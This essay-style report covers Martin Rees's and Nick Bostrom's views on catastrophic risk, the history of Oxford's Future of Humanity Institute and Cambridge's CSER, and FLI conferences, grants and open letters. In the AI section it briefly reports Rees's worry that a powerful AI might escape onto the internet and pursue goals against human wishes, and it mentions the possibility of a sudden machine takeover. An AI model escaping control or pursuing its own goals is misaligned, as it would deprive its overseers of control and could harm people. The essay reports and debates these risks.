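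In 2022 Rees and Pinker adopted a rule for settling their bet. The science writer Matt Ridley explained in December 2024 that Rees would win if at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had stated by the end of that year that Covid more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. An agency's silence therefore counted in Pinker's favour. Most of the agencies had taken no position, and one, Public Health England, no longer existed. The rule followed a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim*, where the median estimate of 579 forecasters was 2%.

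Pinker expected to win the bet, and under that rule Rees almost certainly lost. Yet Pinker told Ridley he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, so he thought the facts probably favoured Rees. Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards a laboratory origin, but he hoped nobody would ever find out, because identifying a culprit would worsen relations between the United States and China. In *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) conceded that winning would not settle the scientific question.

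The Covid pandemic was a clearer test of Rees's view that modern societies are brittle. He told Salon (2018) that a pandemic would cause "catastrophic social disruption" long before the number of cases reached 1%, once hospitals could no longer cope. A year earlier he had worried that even one casualty per thousand people might lead to social breakdown. Covid killed about one American in 300 and overwhelmed hospitals in several countries, but governments, food supplies and power grids kept working. A deadlier virus might have caused the breakdown he feared, but his argument that repeated outrages could lead to the collapse of civilisation depends on societies being brittle, and the evidence from Covid counts against that.

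### His comments on AI

In 2015 the website Edge put its annual question to scientists and writers, asking what they thought about machines that think. Rees answered that experts disagreed about how fast AI would advance, but that few doubted the direction. He imagined a computer powerful enough to give its controller dominance in finance and strategy. He also asked whether such a machine would stay docile, since it might get into the internet and pursue goals unrelated to human wishes. He evidently thought the kind of scenario Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* was possible in principle.

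In the same answer, he said that over cosmic timescales he expected human thought to be a brief forerunner of a machine-dominated culture spreading far beyond the Earth.

By 2017 Rees was also talking about jobs, telling Hulme that machines would take over routine accountancy, medical diagnosis and legal work, while plumbing and gardening would be among the hardest jobs to automate. He argued that governments should therefore redistribute wealth on a massive scale, using the money that robots "earned" to pay for secure, dignified jobs such as caring for the young and the old.

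Both strands run through Rees's later book on humanity's prospects, *On the Future* (2018). In it he warns of an "emergent threat from technically empowered mavericks", which is essentially his 2003 argument with AI added. The New Statesman's reviewer was struck by how calmly Rees viewed the prospect of machines replacing our species, since he suggested that our successors might achieve things we could not understand.

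Rees's optimism about our machine successors depends on whether they would be conscious, which he regards as an open question. He thought we might welcome a future that belonged to conscious machines, but that it would be bleak if they were "zombies" with no inner experience.

Rees's more immediate worry is dependence on AI. According to another peer's summing-up in Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), he warned the House of Lords in July 2023 against relying too heavily on AI and criticised the concentration of power in the industry. When he signed a public statement on extinction risk from AI that year, he said he worried less about a takeover by superhuman machines than about large interconnected systems that might fail and be hard to repair.

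A failure of this kind does not require hostile goals or superintelligence. If the same software helped to run power grids, payments and hospitals, one hidden fault could spread through all of them. Alignment research would not be enough to prevent this, because a system can have exactly the goals its makers intended and still break down. Backup systems and staff who still know how to work without AI would help more.

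One can fear a breakdown this decade and still look forward to machine successors in the distant future, but it is harder to do both if superintelligence is only a few years away. In 2015 Rees noted that cautious people expected these changes to take centuries. A gradual succession that people had time to consider would be very different from a sudden takeover that killed those now alive, and his hopes for the far future do not make such a takeover more acceptable.

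### Regulation and the Royal Society letter

Rees wants rules for powerful technologies but has little faith that governments can enforce them. In 2015 he said that AI, like synthetic biology, already needed guidelines for responsible innovation. In *On the Future* he argued that people should be able to learn and contest a computer's reasons for recommending surgery or a prison sentence. He and Pinker saw a case for better security and independent monitoring at laboratories that study lethal pathogens. In Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, he said that many of the crucial issues "need to be handled globally", but that governments concentrate on the short term.

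Rees's pessimism comes from comparing past and present biology. In 1975 leading molecular biologists could meet in California and agree on which experiments to avoid, because the field was small. Research is now global and commercial, and he told Hulme that controlling it is as hopeless as enforcing drug or tax laws worldwide. He expects somebody somewhere to do whatever is possible.

That reasoning applies only partly to AI. Training the most advanced models takes enormous data centres filled with specialised chips, which makes it more like building nuclear weapons than working in a small laboratory, and inspectors could find such sites. Rees's comparison with drug laws fits much better once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. His argument therefore supports regulating training more than trying to police every user.

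In September 2026 a group of mathematicians asked the Royal Society, which Rees once led, to declare the pace of AI development an "emergency". Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, announced that 42 Fellows had written to the society's president, Paul Nurse. They excluded people who worked with the AI industry to show that the alarm was more than company hype, so Terence Tao, who supported the letter, could not sign it. Almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026).

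Rees was probably not among the original 42 signatories. He is a Fellow and studied mathematics as an undergraduate, but he made his career in astrophysics, and the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* begins "We, as mathematicians". Whether he added his name later is unconfirmed. The letter's subject, the implications of AI for "humanity and civilisation", is close to his concerns, but that does not show that he signed it.

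## The Oxford and Cambridge centres, and FLI's conferences, grants and letters

The centres that Bostrom and Rees helped start at Oxford and Cambridge both sent people to FLI's conferences, and in 2015 they jointly won its largest grant. Only the Cambridge centre still exists.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with enough money for three years. Most of it came from James Martin, a writer on technology who had endowed a new interdisciplinary school at Oxford. Sandberg, one of FHI's senior researchers, writes in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that the most surprising thing about FHI is that it ever started. Academic funders like subjects with a track record and an obvious home department, and FHI's subject had neither.

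For the first few years FHI employed only three researchers besides Bostrom, and they did some of their work mainly because somebody would pay for it. Their first large project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Later the reinsurance company Amlin gave £0.9 million for research into whether insurers were endangering the whole industry by relying on the same imperfect models of catastrophe.

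AI became central more or less by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. The book's success greatly increased FHI's funding. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about ten times what Martin's school had provided in its first round of funding, which lasted until 2012. Shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff.

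### What its researchers worked out

Some of FHI's best work was about how to estimate the chance of things that have never happened. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall asked how often natural hazards would wipe out a species like ours. Humans have survived for about 200,000 years. If the yearly probability of natural extinction is μ, the chance of lasting that long is roughly

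e^(−200,000μ)

If μ were 1 in 14,000, this chance would be less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. If μ were 1 in 87,000, or a little over 0.1% per century, the chance would be about 10%, which makes even that rate rather unlikely.

One objection is that only survivors are around to do the calculation, a selection effect that Bostrom and Tegmark had described in 2005. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues argued that this was unlikely to change the result much. If they are right, anyone who puts the risk of extinction this century at several per cent must think that nearly all of it comes from human activity. But the calculation only sets a limit on estimates of natural risk, so it gives no reason to think human-made risks are that large.

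Another paper, by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg, is about calculations that produce very small risks. Suppose physicists work out that a new particle accelerator has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious mistake in their argument, and that if they have made one, the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand. The total risk is then

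0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

or about a hundred times the figure they calculated. My numbers here would be easy to dispute, especially the last one, but almost any plausible choice has the same effect: the possibility of error matters more than the risk in the calculation. Rees had worried about such experiments in *Our Final Hour*, and when FHI's researchers examined the existing safety analyses for accelerators they found them somewhat flawed.

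In later work at FHI, Bostrom proposed the "vulnerable world hypothesis", that at some level of technology civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless the world has achieved the right kind of global coordination. Ord brought the institute's ideas to a wider public in *The Precipice* (2020), which the British prime minister quoted in a speech to the United Nations.

FHI also had influence through the people who passed through it. Its group blog, Overcoming Bias, gave rise to the forum LessWrong, where many people first encountered arguments about AI risk. In 2017, Allan Dafoe started an AI governance programme that grew into FHI's largest team. Sandberg acknowledges that outside associates often did most of the work of building these fields.

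### FHI's last years

In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from raising money or hiring. Sandberg says a "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy followed, because the institute was used to moving quickly and the faculty had rigid rules. One administrator jokingly defined a unit of work, the "Oxford", as reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it.

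Dafoe's team left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Many junior researchers left too. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Oxford gave a much shorter explanation. It told reporters that it regularly reviews how it organises research and had decided after such a review to close the institute, whose contribution to the field it acknowledged. This is compatible with Sandberg's account but explains very little. Sandberg admits he is biased, and the faculty might remember those years differently, with a philosophy department having to administer an institute that had grown too large for it. Either way, FHI was not short of money, since a large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent.

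In January 2023, Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email to a mailing list in which he had written that Black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. Oxford investigated and, according to a letter Bostrom later published, concluded that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere.

### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

Rees, Price and Tallinn had help from Oxford when they founded CSER in 2012. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been FHI's administrator, became CSER's first executive director. Sandberg describes FHI and CSER as "sibling institutes".

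CSER has covered more subjects than FHI did in its later years, including biodiversity, farming and the climate, and its range is closer to that of *Our Final Hour*. In 2017 it brought policymakers and academics together to discuss the Biological Weapons Convention. They identified the speed of research as a central difficulty, because the convention's institutions could hardly keep up. CSER also asked 30 European and American experts to identify emerging issues in biological engineering, and presented the 20 they chose to the convention's member states.

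In 2016, some of CSER's work on AI moved to a new Cambridge centre led by Price, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. CSER also kept working on AI, and in 2018 it and partners from technology companies and security think tanks published a report on how criminals and governments might misuse the technology.

CSER's influence on policy is harder to judge. It helped set up an all-party group on future generations in the British Parliament, a definite but modest result. Rees and the economist Partha Dasgupta organised workshops with the Vatican, and supporters credit one of them with influencing Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. CSER researchers also called for business school rankings to take account of sustainability, and four days later the Financial Times announced a complete review of its method. The newspaper had probably been considering a review already,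 since it announced one so soon after the call.

In 2026 CSER is still a research centre at Cambridge. It joined the university's new Institute for Technology and Humanity in 2023, together with the Leverhulme centre.

### Puerto Rico, 2015

FLI held its first conference on AI in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, with funding and organisational support from Tallinn and CSER. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on the economy, on law and ethics, and on how and when people might build human-level AI. Bostrom spoke in the session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", along with Musk, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman.

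FLI kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. It later posted Bostrom's slides but no video of his talk. FLI's *The Future of AI* (2015) does not include Rees in its participants' biographies, and he probably did not attend, although Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh came from CSER.

The conference led to an open letter calling for research on how to make AI "robust and beneficial", with a list of research priorities attached. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) recounts that Musk committed $10 million to such research after seeing how many leading AI researchers had signed the letter.

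### Asilomar, 2017

Two years later FLI invited its grant winners to a workshop at Asilomar in California, followed by a larger conference. The schedule in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists Bostrom as a speaker at both. His conference talk was "Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem". In *Highlights of Beneficial AI 2017* (2017), the blogger pinouchon picked it as one of the most interesting talks.

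The control problem is roughly how to align a superintelligence. The governance problem is how to get people and institutions to develop and use it well, which they might fail to do even if they could control it perfectly. FHI set up Dafoe's governance programme the same year, for much the same reason. Bostrom also joined Musk, Russell, the DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis and five others on a panel about what would happen, and what they would like to happen, if researchers built AGI.

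Rees did attend this conference. On the last morning he sat on a panel about policy and governance with people from Human Rights Watch, the American Civil Liberties Union and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.

The main result of the Asilomar conference was a set of 23 principles. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017) describes participants meeting in small groups to find principles they could all accept. FLI kept only those that at least 90% of participants supported. More than 1,500 people had signed the principles by the end of the month, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017).

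The last principle is that superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and benefit all humanity, not just one state or organisation. Bostrom had proposed almost exactly this rule in *Superintelligence*, where he called it the common good principle. His influence on an FLI text is clearer here than anywhere else. But the principles were not binding. Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were at Asilomar and went on to lead companies in the race that FLI now wants to stop.

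### Puerto Rico, 2019

The third conference was about AGI and what people should want from it. According to the programme in *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019), FLI surveyed the participants and arranged panels on the questions that divided them most, such as whether to build superintelligence and who should be in control.

Bostrom discussed what goal civilisation should strive for on a panel with the psychologist Joshua Greene and the philosopher Amanda Askell, who then worked at OpenAI. The next morning he debated possible paths to AGI with the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and two other researchers. FLI published videos of both discussions.

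Martin Rees almost certainly did not attend the Beneficial AGI 2019 conference. The only Rees among the biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019) is Tobias Rees, who studied philosophy and anthropology. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Beneficial AGI 2019 Conference* (2019) mentions Tallinn, several staff and Bostrom, whom it describes as a CSER adviser, but not Martin Rees, who co-founded the centre.

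The participants finished by voting electronically on which action items to prioritize. The vote attracted much less attention than the 2015 letter or the Asilomar principles.

### The grant to Bostrom's centre

On 1 July 2015 FLI announced that it would give about $7 million to 37 teams chosen from nearly 300 applicants. (FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives the total as $6.5 million.) Most of the money came from Musk, and Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000.

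One of the 37 projects was a research centre led by Bostrom. The table of awards in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists a recommended $1.5 million for it, more than a fifth of the table's total, under the name "Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence". According to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, Bostrom told the press that the centre would study the long-term effects of AI, the strategic consequences of systems more capable than humans, and possible policy responses. It opened in 2016, and Bostrom was still its director in 2017, when the Future of Life Institute's *EVA Participant BIOS* appeared.

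Cambridge was a partner in the grant. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* (2015) announced £1 million, roughly the same sum in pounds, for FHI and CSER together, and said the programme's largest grant was for their joint centre.

How much of the $1.5 million centre grant reached Cambridge is less clear. Sandberg writes that FHI's researchers received $1.8 million from this round. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* reports that two of them, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Owain Evans, had won separate grants. The 36 awards other than the centre's averaged about $150,000, so two of typical size plus the full centre grant would come to about $1.8 million. Sandberg therefore probably counted the whole centre grant as FHI's, either because Cambridge's share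 was small or because Oxford received the money first and passed some of it on.

Bostrom was on FLI's scientific advisory board when he won its largest grant. Oxford stressed that all the applications had gone through "a thorough academic review process", but neither its announcement nor FLI's press release mentions his advisory role or any rule for applicants with ties to FLI. It is therefore unknown whether he had to declare an interest or FLI kept his friends away from the decision.

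Tallinn, another connection, had co-founded both FLI and CSER, so one of FLI's directors had a stake in the success of a centre that shared the grant. Daniel Dewey was a research fellow at FHI at the time of the January conference. According to Open Philanthropy, which later hired him, he was "highly involved" in helping FLI administer the call for proposals.

None of this shows that the review was unfair. Few groups were working on AI policy of this kind in 2015, and an impartial panel might well have chosen FHI. But when a field is so small that funders, reviewers and applicants all know each other, outsiders can't tell a deserved grant from a favour unless the funder explains how it handled the conflict of interest. FLI should have done so when it announced the award.

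### Who signed what

Bostrom and Rees both signed the January 2015 letter, which did not call for a halt to AI development. Rees also signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which gave reducing the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Bostrom's signature on it is unconfirmed.

Neither man is confirmed to have signed the Asilomar principles, the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* or the March 2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Future of Life Institute lists among its recent projects. Of the four, they are most likely to have signed the Asilomar principles, because both took part in the conference and CSER said that its researchers and advisers had helped to develop and agree the principles.

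A missing signature is little evidence of what Bostrom or Rees thought of a letter. Price and Tallinn, the other two founders of CSER, both signed the pause letter, but we can't infer Rees's view from that. People leave their names off open letters because they dislike a phrase, because nobody asked them, or because they would rather make the argument in their own words. Bostrom has made his own arguments at length about pauses, and Rees has done so about regulation.
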